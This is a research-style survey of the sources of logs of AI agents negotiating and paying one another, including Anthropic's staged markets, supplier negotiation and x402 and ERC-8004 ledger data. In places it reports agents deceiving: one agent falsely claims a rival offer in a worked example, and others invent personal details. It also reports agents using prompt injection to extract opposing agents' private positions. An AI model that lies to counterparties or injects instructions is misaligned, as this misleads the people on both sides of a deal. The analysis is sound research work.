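# Sources and access barriers for logs of agent-to-agent interaction in deployment

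## What a record of agents dealing with each other contains, and who holds it

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as sending offers or payments, for someone else. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and work through many steps with little human input. People use them to shop and compare prices, and firms use them to answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. As more people and firms use agents, the agents increasingly deal with each other. For example, one agent asks for a discount, another refuses, and the two agree on a price that no person entered. These dealings leave records on several companies' computers, and few people outside those companies can read them.

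Researchers want the records to check their own experiments. They usually test whether a language model cooperates by having it play a game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

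A gap that wide would matter in a market, but it may not survive outside the game. Affonso found that models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not ask for less when they bargained over a sum. In matches between different models, they demanded roughly 32 to 51% whatever the cooperation rate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which covers 12,000 pairs of players and five languages, reports that cooperation changes when experimenters rescale the payoffs, although the game stays formally the same. If a model behaves differently in two games, or at two sizes of stake in one game, a laboratory result is weak evidence of how it would behave in a sale of real goods.

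*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes the general case for ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well a score forecasts performance under conditions the test did not include. Measuring predictive validity for cooperation requires observations from actual use, which are scarce. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it knew very little about how agents behave alongside other agents in complex real-world settings.

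### Parties, logs and settings

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The operator runs the agent, which includes writing its standing instructions, connecting it to tools and paying for the computing. The developer trains the underlying model. One company can fill all three roles, but commonly a shopper is the principal, a start-up is the operator and a large AI laboratory is the developer.

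Here, agent-to-agent interaction means an exchange in which automated agents choose the moves on both sides and no person approves each move. This excludes much of what firms already do. Walmart adopted an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*), but where a person answers for the supplier, only one side is an agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, observed that the shopping and customer-service agents then on the market were mostly designed for settings with no agent on the other side. So even a very large log of agent activity may contain few dealings between agents.

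A log is any stored record of what agents did, from a bare payment entry to a full transcript. A trace is a log of one agent's run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls (requests to outside software such as a search engine) and sometimes the reasoning text the model wrote before acting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. They want all three because two runs can end the same way for different reasons. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its examiners and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it. They also warn that an agent's inputs come from several sources, which can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They write about testing, where one evaluator usually controls most of the systems involved,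 whereas in commerce the sources are separate companies.

Logs also differ by setting. In a simulation, researchers invent the goods, the money and the principals. In a staged market, researchers set up the market, but the agents trade real goods on behalf of volunteers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, the volunteers were employees and the goods were their own belongings. In deployment, agents act for real principals, with real consequences, outside any study. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) defines permeability as the extent to which events inside a market of agents affect the outside economy, and vice versa. Permeability varies across these settings, and simulations have almost none.

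Simulations do have scale and control. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations. Each of five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 product listings. The researchers drew both sides' secret price limits at random and gave every agent the same prompt template, which included bargaining advice. Bansal and colleagues built a market with search, messages, orders and payments for up to 100 synthetic customers and 300 synthetic businesses. Liu, Gu and Song (2026), in *AgenticPay*, defined 111 tasks, ranging from one buyer facing one seller to markets with many of each.

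The researchers in these studies have complete records because they wrote every input. But they also chose the mix of models, prompts and tools, so their results cannot show what mix people use or how often a given failure happens in deployment. For example, a simulation can show that a model sometimes accepts a bad price, but not how many buyers lose money that way. Simulations also lack principals who give vague orders and regret them later, and firms that tune their agents for profit and keep the tuning secret.

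### The five parts of a useful record

A useful record of agents dealing with each other has five parts: the agents' identities, their instructions, the options open to them, the messages they exchanged and the outcome. When a deployment log shows a buyer's agent offering far less than the asking price, the model may tend to open low, the principal may have told it to, or the budget may leave no room for a higher offer. An agent cooperates, roughly, when it passes up a gain it could have taken and the two sides together end up better off. To judge this, an observer has to know what else the agent could have done and what each alternative was worth to both sides.

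Each agent's identity has to include its model and version, its operator and its principal. In Affonso's data, cooperation within OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. The developer's name was still the strongest predictor of cooperation, ahead of a model's size or generation, but a log that gave only that name would hide these large differences between versions. Identity also shows whether the agents acted for separate parties. If one operator runs both agents, an easy agreement between them may be a test or a way to inflate sales figures.

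Agents' instructions are worth recording because they can change how agents behave even when the model is the same. Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents in a competition, and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their conduct came from the prompts. Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals but claimed less for themselves in those deals. It is unclear how strong the effect is in commerce, since Anthropic found no significant effect from aggressive instructions in its staged market.

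An agent's instructions here have to include everything in its prompt, facts as well as orders. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told every buyer's agent to get the lowest possible price and varied the budget. Agents with large budgets gave in sooner, and agents with small ones won bigger discounts on the same products. Judged by their offers alone, the agents with large budgets would look generous. Information about the other side also affects results. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) held models, markets and rules fixed and changed only what each agent knew about its counterpart. When agents trading two kinds of goods saw the other side's exact valuations instead of a ranking, the total gains of two GPT-6 Sol agents fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum, while those of two Claude Sonnet 5 agents rose from 72.1% to 85.6%.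 A few lines of a model's prompt can therefore make it look better or worse at cooperating in the same market.

Logs most easily leave out the options agents had, because an option that nobody took produces no event. In 200 of the 600 listings that Bergemann and colleagues used, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. The researchers knew which listings those were, but in a deployment log, a negotiation that failed for this reason looks just like one that failed because an agent was stubborn. Acceptances are also ambiguous, because an agent that accepts at once may be accommodating or may have stopped looking. Bansal and colleagues found that most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses their search returned, and that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received.

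Interpreting a negotiation also requires knowing what each option is worth to each agent. Erdogan and colleagues count a counteroffer as extractive when it raises the proposer's own gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. This defines an uncooperative move precisely, but applying the definition requires knowing both agents' private valuations. In one of their markets, two agents that saw each other's rankings swapped two units for two and reached the highest possible total. When the agents saw each other's exact valuations, one got two units for one, which was better for that agent but reduced the total to 75% of the maximum. Both trades look reasonable in a transcript that omits the valuations.

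Messages contain promises, threats and claims about rival offers, and they show whether a price was an offer. In free text, a figure might be a binding bid, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving agents one command for making offers and another for talking, but real correspondence rarely separates the two. Messages also reveal manipulation. Bansal and colleagues tested tactics that included fake awards and prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it. An agent that makes a concession because of such text isn't cooperating.

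The outcome covers the agreed price, whether the payment went through, whether the goods arrived and whether the deal respected the principal's limits. Those limits need to be in the record because Zhu and colleagues saw buyers' agents overspend their budgets and sellers' agents sell below wholesale cost, mistakes that look like generosity to an outside observer. When agents deal repeatedly, the record has to continue through the last round, because their behavior can change there. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at rates above 54% through the ninth round but did not cooperate at all in the tenth.

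### A used laptop

An invented sale shows how the five parts of a record end up with different holders. Dana wants a used laptop and authorises a shopping agent to spend up to $480. A start-up runs the agent on a model from developer A, with standing instructions to open with a low offer and never reveal the customer's limit. The agent searches using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling tools and data sources. It finds a laptop listed at $460 by a repair shop on a large marketplace, and an equally good one for $420 on a different site.

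The shop will accept $350 or more. A sales-software firm operates the shop's agent, which runs on a model from developer B. Another buyer has already bid $370 for the same machine through the marketplace.

Dana's agent offers $340. The shop's agent replies with $430 and mentions a new battery. Dana's agent falsely claims to have found the same model elsewhere for $390. The shop's agent comes down to $405, Dana's agent accepts, and a payment processor transfers the money.

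We assume that each party keeps all the data that reaches it, though contracts, deletion rules and storage costs often mean that it keeps less.

| Party | What it could store | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Dana (buyer) | Her request, her $480 limit, the receipt | The start-up's standing instructions; the shop's minimum and the rival bid |
| Repair shop (seller) | Its $350 minimum, the rival bid, the sale | Dana's limit; her agent's model, instructions and search results |
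| Developer A | Exact version of the buyer's model; that agent's prompt, reasoning, search results and messages | The shop's instructions and the rival bid; proof of payment |
| Developer B | Exact version of the seller's model; that agent's prompt, reasoning and messages, including the rival bid if the agent read it | Dana's limit and the $420 listing; proof of payment |
| Start-up (operator, buyer's side) | Dana's account, all her agent's instructions, the $420 listing, the messages, the order confirmation | The shop's model, instructions and minimum; the rival bid |
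| Sales-software firm (operator, seller's side) | The shop's account, instructions and minimum; the rival bid, the messages, the sale | Dana's limit; her agent's model and instructions; the $420 listing |
| Marketplace | Both accounts, the listing, the rival bid, the messages, the price, any later complaint | Both agents' models and instructions; both price limits; the $420 listing |
| Payment processor | Payer, payee, $405, the time, any refund | The agents' models and instructions; the options; the messages |

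No row is complete, and the missing data can change which side appears to have done better. A common measure is each side's share of the surplus, which is the difference between the two price limits. With a buyer's limit *b*, a seller's limit *s* and a price *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*). With Dana's limit of $480 and the shop's of $350, the surplus is $130. Dana gets $75 of it, or 58%, so the shop's agent appears to have conceded more. But Dana could buy an equal machine elsewhere for $420, and the shop could already get $370 from another buyer. With those prices as the limits, the surplus is $50 and Dana gets $15 of it, or 30%, so the shop's agent looks like the tougher bargainer. The first calculation needs data from both sides of the sale, and the second also needs a listing from another site and a bid from a third party.

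The false claim about the $390 laptop is similarly hard to catch. The marketplace has a record of the claim but cannot see what the agent found on the other site. The shop, which lost money because of the lie, could not compare the claim with the search results, but the start-up and developer A could, because they have both.

Who holds which records also depends on how messages and money travel. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets agents find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. If the agents had written to each other directly over A2A, the marketplace might have stored little beyond the listing. The x402 protocol lets software pay for a web request, usually in a dollar-backed digital token on a public ledger. If Dana's agent had paid that way, anyone could have looked up the transfer.

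Some arrangements put more of the record in one organisation's hands. If both operators rented the same developer's model, that developer would have both agents' prompts and reasoning on its servers. However, these would sit under two customers' accounts with nothing that obviously links them, and the developer would still depend on the agents' own reports for the payment. A marketplace that offered its own buying and selling agents would come closer to having a full record. The simplest way to get one is for a single organisation to supply the model, run every agent and host the market, as Anthropic did for its staff.

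## Markets where agents bargain for people and firms

The phrase "agent marketplace" covers three different businesses, and only one of them produces records of agents dealing with each other.

A catalogue sells agents much as an app store sells apps. Its owner keeps records of listings, customers, licences and reviews. Those records can show that a manufacturer bought a negotiating agent in March, but not how the agent negotiated, because it negotiates later, on the manufacturer's systems or the vendor's.

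An online shop that lets agents use its ordinary checkout records the account, basket, address and payment for each purchase. The shop set the price before the agent arrived, so the agent could only pay it or leave. If the agent compared other shops first, that comparison is in the agent operator's log. In *Agents*, Choudary (2026) distinguishes software that gathers existing offers for a shopper from software that deals directly with agents on the other side. Gathering offers changes where the shopper enters a market, while direct dealing could change how the market works.

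In a bargaining market, agents act for both the buyer and the seller. The host stores the listings and every offer and reply, including those from negotiations that ended without a deal, which catalogues and checkout records don't show. A host that doesn't also run the agents lacks their instructions and price limits, as the marketplace did in Dana's laptop sale.

Even a full set of these records would cover an unusual group of purchases. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write that demand for agents depends partly on how people weigh the quality of a decision against the effort saved. If people mostly hand over purchases they care little about, an agent that settles quickly for a mediocre price may be doing what its principal wants.

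### Project Deal

The best-documented bargaining market is Project Deal, which Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. The interviews covered what they would sell and for how much, what they hoped to buy, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers went into a system prompt (standing instructions) for their agent. Everyone had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold.

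The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software gave them turns in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language, with no set format for bids, and could not consult their principals.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only Run A counted, and staff met to hand over the goods sold in it. Participants learned which run counted and how the runs differed only after they had answered a survey. In Run A, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

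The four runs produced 782 deals, about three-quarters of which never led to an exchange. These include every deal in the two runs with random assignment, so the main evidence on the two models comes from agreements nobody carried out. This probably matters less than it seems, because participants gave their instructions without knowing which run would count.

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. The intervals are approximate and are derived from the published estimates and p-values.

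| Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
| Price when Opus sells, all four runs | +$2.68 | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
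| Price when Opus buys, all four runs | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The estimate for completed deals is the most certain. The average participant made between five and six deals per run, so two more is a large difference. The price effects are in the same direction for buyers and sellers, but their size is uncertain. The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so the seller's advantage could be a few cents on a typical item or a large part of its price.

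Individual examples make the gap look larger than it usually was. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) retells the case of a broken folding bike that sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, a difference about ten times the average effect for sellers. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, but those averages cover different goods. The estimates in the last three rows of the table are more reliable because they compare each item with itself across runs.

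Prices exist only for items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimated effect could be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding promising partners. The agents in each run also shared one market, so an Opus agent may have made a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The 2.07 extra deals therefore measure the gap between the two groups, not how many more deals there would be if everyone had Opus.

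Participants with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for those with Opus. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.378). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus, so the fairness ratings are better evidence.

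Baronchelli's explanation for the result is that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That describes ordinary use well, but in the experiment Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs before asking them to rank the runs. If people miss a bad bargain even when they can see the alternatives, customer ratings are a poor way to find one, and researchers need the logs.

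The evidence that instructions affected outcomes is weaker than the evidence that models did. Claude read the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.778). However, participants chose their own instructions, and people who want hard bargaining may differ from their colleagues in what they own and how much they will pay. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects performance.

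The messages contain details that the prices do not, and some of those details are false. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and the agent that accepted apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude invented such details because it was playing a person online. Someone who had only the messages might believe that the employee whose agent accepted the offer had really moved, and would need the interview to find out otherwise. Another agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that no one could identify from the negotiation alone.

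Anthropic published an article with selected exchanges and an appendix with its methods and full regression results. It does not appear to have released the complete transcripts, the agents' prompts or the data on individual deals, which limits what readers can learn from the published exchanges. In one exchange over a folding bike, the buyer's agent said it had up to $100 to spend, the seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. Anthropic collected sellers' minimum prices, but the published exchange doesn't include this seller's, so a reader cannot work out how the two sides divided the surplus.

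### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and struck deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

This time, Anthropic also measured what people wanted without relying on the agents' interviews. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the one their agent would have given. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books, on average. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short interview, but random ordering would agree on about 50%.

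Errors of this size make it hard to judge cooperation from a transcript. Suppose an agent gives up a thriller that its principal would have loved and takes a biography that the principal will never open. The agent looks generous, but it may have misunderstood what the principal likes. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. Someone reading a deployment log would have no independent ranking of the principal's preferences to help them tell generosity from misunderstanding.

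Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's comparison because the researchers varied the instructions on purpose instead of relying on what participants had asked for. But the result applies only to the models and instructions they tried. If those models differed greatly and the instructions only slightly, the choice of model would have the larger effect even if other instructions could matter a great deal.

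The reruns fall somewhere between a staged market and a simulation, because they used real people's preferences but the trades were hypothetical. Their transcripts would be especially useful to outside researchers, who could compare how different models act for the same person in the same market. It is unclear whether outsiders can get the transcripts.

### How complete the two records are

Because Anthropic ran both markets from end to end, it could keep almost all five parts of a useful record.

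| Part of the record | Project Deal | Project Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Complete: each agent's participant, model and run | Complete: each agent's participant and model |
| Instructions | Complete: the interview and the system prompt | Complete: the chat, plus the changes made in the reruns |
| Options | Nearly complete: all listings and offers, with sellers' asking and minimum prices, but only a rough idea of what buyers would pay | Nearly complete: the books on offer and each person's ranking of ten |
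| Messages | Complete: everything the agents posted | Complete: the agents' pitches and haggling |
| Outcome | Complete for deals and prices; 52 of 69 participants finished the survey | Complete for trades, with rankings to judge them against |

The weaknesses are that participants were volunteers from one company and would see each other at work the next day. One of them asked for a friendly agent because the market was among coworkers and he did not want to seem like a haggler. An agent that follows such an instruction will look cooperative in the log, but strangers selling to each other online have less reason to give it.

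Every agent was also a Claude model, so neither market can show whether a model's developer matters as much in trade as it did in Affonso's games. Having agents on both sides also hides any advantage their writing may have over people's. As Baronchelli recounts, Laurito and colleagues found that language models choosing between comparable products tended to favour descriptions written by language models. Claude wrote all the listings in Project Deal, so no human seller could lose out this way.

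The stakes were low because typical prices were around $12 and the employer supplied the spending money. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects agents to face very different incentives among corporations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding that customers do better with the stronger model, because it sells both models it compared. This interest is a good reason to want the deal-level data, though not to reject the result.

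Because those data cover whole markets, they could also show whether agents develop shared conventions. Baronchelli and coauthors had groups of language-model agents play a game that rewarded each agent for choosing the same name as its partner. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually. Baronchelli expects going prices and standard terms to emerge among trading agents in a similar way. The full records of Project Deal's four runs would be much more useful for studying this than a thousand traces from unconnected shoppers, because a researcher could check whether the agents settled on a usual discount and whether it was the same in each run.

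### Automated supplier negotiation

Firms already use automated negotiators for contracts with far more at stake. Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use them at scale, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS. The agents handle more supplier deals than a human team could, and the resulting terms are binding.

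It is less clear how many of these negotiations have agents on both sides. A supplier negotiating with a large customer's software could have a sales manager type the replies, or it could use its own agent. There appears to be no public figure for how often suppliers use agents. The customer may not know either, since both kinds of reply can arrive as text in the same window.

The customer's log would contain its agent's instructions, the supplier's replies, the agreed terms and whether the goods arrived on time. It would lack the supplier's minimum price and its other offers. In the simulated supply chain of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents record their private reasoning and their beliefs about the other side alongside each public offer. In commerce, two companies with opposing interests would each hold their own agent's private notes.

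Supplier contracts are also harder to interpret than the sale of a bike because they settle several terms at once. A buyer that accepts a 1% higher price in return for an extra 60 days to pay may have conceded nothing, but a spreadsheet of opening and final prices would show only the concession on price. To judge whether the buyer gave ground overall, an observer needs to know what the delay is worth to each firm, which depends on their borrowing costs and cash reserves.

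Public information about these systems is mostly limited to the fact that they exist. PYMNTS's evidence on what makes an AI negotiator succeed comes from the academic competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, which has since grown to more than 180,000 negotiations, rather than from contracts at the three companies. Firms may want to keep their logs private for security as well as to meet their confidentiality obligations to suppliers. One successful competition entry used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions, and a company that published its agent's prompts and transcripts could be showing suppliers how to do the same.

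### Consumer services

A consumer service where strangers' agents haggle with each other would fill much of the gap between Anthropic's staff markets and closed corporate systems. Writers in the second half of 2026 mostly treated such services as imminent. In August, Anthropic wrote that real-world interactions between agents were about to increase and that true multiagent systems were still in their infancy. In October, Choudary named Muse and Instinct as consumer agents that can search, evaluate and "eventually" transact. In late November, Baronchelli still described routine dealings between different owners' agents as the next step. Small services may well have started without attracting such coverage.

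Anthropic seems to be preparing for such a market. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported that the company was consulting law firms before sending its own agents to negotiate, to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. If a developer writes such professional norms into its agents, a concession in a log may reflect the developer's rules as much as the principal's wishes or the model's own tendencies. Researchers would then need access to those rules along with the agents' other instructions.

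Whether a service's records are useful for research would depend on its data terms. The operator would have to keep failed negotiations as well as completed ones, and keep them long enough for researchers to request them. It would also have to store the model version and instructions with each exchange, since it may change both from week to week. Users could contribute records themselves, but only if the service let them export the full negotiation, including the other agent's messages. Baronchelli expects that people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents. Without an export function, users would have little more than that outcome to share.

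## Payments between agents on public ledgers

Anyone can download the whole history of a public ledger, unlike Anthropic's transcripts and firms' supplier negotiations, which are private. A public ledger, or blockchain, is a record of transfers that many computers maintain together. Each account has an address, a long string of characters, instead of a name. Some agents already pay through these ledgers, so outsiders can study their payments without a company's permission.

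### How an x402 payment works

Suppose Dana's shopping agent buys a price history for used laptops from a data service for a cent. With x402, the purchase takes five steps.

| Step | What happens | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks the service's web server for the price history | None |
| Price demand | The server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms: the amount, the token and the address to pay | None |
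| Authorisation | The agent signs a permission to move one cent to that address and sends its request again with the permission attached | None yet |
| Relay | A facilitator, a third party that processes the payment, checks the permission, submits it to the ledger and usually pays the network fee | The facilitator's address |
| Entry on the ledger | The token's software moves the money | Both parties' addresses, the amount, the time and a one-time number that prevents reuse |

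The dollar-backed token is usually USDC. Most of the research covers Base, a ledger that grew out of the crypto exchange Coinbase.

The entry doesn't show what the agent bought, or even that it used x402. The signed permission follows EIP-3009, a general standard under which one party authorises a transfer and another submits it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that USDC's software writes the same two events to the ledger for every transfer of this type. Only the web exchange in the first three steps would distinguish an x402 payment, and it happens off the ledger.

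The ledger entry also doesn't show that the service delivered anything. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran x402's reference software on a test ledger and introduced faults. Some work went unpaid when the service did it before the payment had settled, and some buyers paid and got nothing when the service charged first.

A bigger limitation for research on cooperation is that x402 involves little bargaining. The server sets a price, and the agent pays it or leaves. One version of the protocol lets the price vary up to a limit, but sellers rarely use it. If the seller is a web server with a price list, only the buyer is an agent.

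### Counting the payments

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44,121,384, an average of about 32 cents each, and went from 491,587 addresses to 116,781.

Ledger entries don't label x402 payments, so the researchers needed a rule to identify them. The two obvious rules both include unrelated transfers. Counting every USDC transfer with a signed permission gives 140 million transfers worth $772 million, because other businesses use the same type of transfer for much larger sums. Counting every USDC transfer sent by an address that had ever relayed such a permission gives $42.3 billion, because those addresses also handle trading and companies' reserves.

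Ling and colleagues therefore counted a transfer only if it used a signed permission and came through a known facilitator. They took the facilitators from two independently maintained lists, which agreed on 29 of 30 names. This rule misses payments through unlisted facilitators and could include a few transfers that a listed facilitator relayed for some other purpose. Compared with counting all signed transfers, it lowers the number of payments by less than 3% but the dollar total by 94%, so a dollar figure for x402 is hard to interpret without knowing which transfers were counted.

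### Tracing wallets to a common funder

An operator can inflate the number of payments at almost no cost, because the facilitator covers the network fee and the operator can pay its own addresses and get the money back. Operators have a reason to do this, since public rankings order services by completed payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

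The usual signs of fake trading don't work well for payments between agents. Investigators look for accounts that act at machine speed, send identical small amounts or get their money from one source. But genuine agents also act at machine speed, a data service may charge every customer the same tenth of a cent, and a company that manages agents' wallets may fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether money leaves the group of wallets it started in.

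To find the groups, they took the addresses that received the most payments and looked up who had funded the wallets that paid each one. If a funder dealt almost only with those paying wallets and the recipient, they put all of these wallets in one cluster. They also linked wallets whose addresses had the same improbable ending, which suggests that one party generated them as a batch. They never treated a shared exchange as grounds for merging wallets, since two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange would then look like one operator.

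They then sorted every payment into one of three classes.

| Class | Test | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the payment is inside a cluster from which no money leaves | 21.20% | $23.86 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.42 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.84 million | 29.09% |

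Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds. The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address. About 98.34% of the $415,765 that arrived there went back to the funder. The researchers classed these payments as internal rather than fictitious because the small remainder left the cluster.

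Ling and colleagues describe the first two classes, which make up 84.98% of payments, as operators paying their own addresses. The evidence supports this well for the fictitious class, but the claim is too strong for the internal one. By their definition, an internal cluster could be a company that manages wallets for many customers, with real purchases behind the transfers. As a check, they excluded every cluster based only on shared funding, and the combined share of the two classes fell to 72.38%. This makes it more likely that the wallets in each remaining cluster belong together, but it can't rule out real customers behind them.

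### How much of the trade was independent

The classes give an upper bound of $20,258,746 on trade between independent parties, which is the total of $44,121,384 minus the $23,862,638 in fictitious payments. This bound assumes that every internal payment had a real customer behind it. Without the internal payments, the bound falls to $12,835,402.

The lower figure is the part of that $12.8 million that went to sellers the researchers could name. They identified sellers using Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services, which had 25,163 listings on Base. These listings led to only 811 distinct addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Unattributed payments to addresses in the catalogue came to $187,861.

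The upper bound is about 108 times the lower figure because two large sums may or may not be genuine. About $12.6 million went to addresses outside the catalogue, which could be private services or somebody's spare wallets. A researcher would need the recipients' names and proof that they sold something to tell which. The other $7.4 million is the internal payments, and checking those would require the cluster operators' customer accounts. None of this evidence is on the ledger, so a longer study of the same data would not bring the two figures much closer.

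The true figure could be lower than even $187,861 because, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, a seller could have bought its own service from a wallet that the method failed to link to it. They also trained a statistical model on several hundred hand-labelled payers, and it classed 87.8% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. They rightly keep this result out of their bounds, because the labellers may have mistaken ordinary agents for fakes.

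The payments also don't resemble a market in which agents shop around. The 20 largest groups in the payment network, each centred on one operator, account for 93% of payments. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common. Researchers would find few cases of agents choosing between rival sellers.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in the 30 days up to early August 2026, worth about $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. It describes this as an active market with a broad range of sellers, but Jin, Wu and colleagues counted each address as a separate participant and did not check for common funders. Sellers outnumber buyers by five to one, whereas in Ling and colleagues' earlier data payers outnumbered recipients by about four to one. The change could come from thousands of new services or from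 one operator that spreads its payments over thousands of addresses. The last large jump in Ling and colleagues' data, in June, came from a single pair of addresses.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, a standard for giving agents public identities and reputations, went live on the Ethereum ledger in January 2026. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent's services. In its reputation registry, clients post scores for agents they have used. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it.

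They studied the other two registries on three ledgers up to 13 May 2026, by which time there were 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Scores posted | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
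| Rated agents with no scores left after removing those reviewers' scores | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Scores with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Altogether, roughly 12,000 agents (7%) had a valid file that listed a service. Many of the others are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file, and owners had registered nearly half of all agents in batches. But some large owners aren't trying to inflate the number of agents. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

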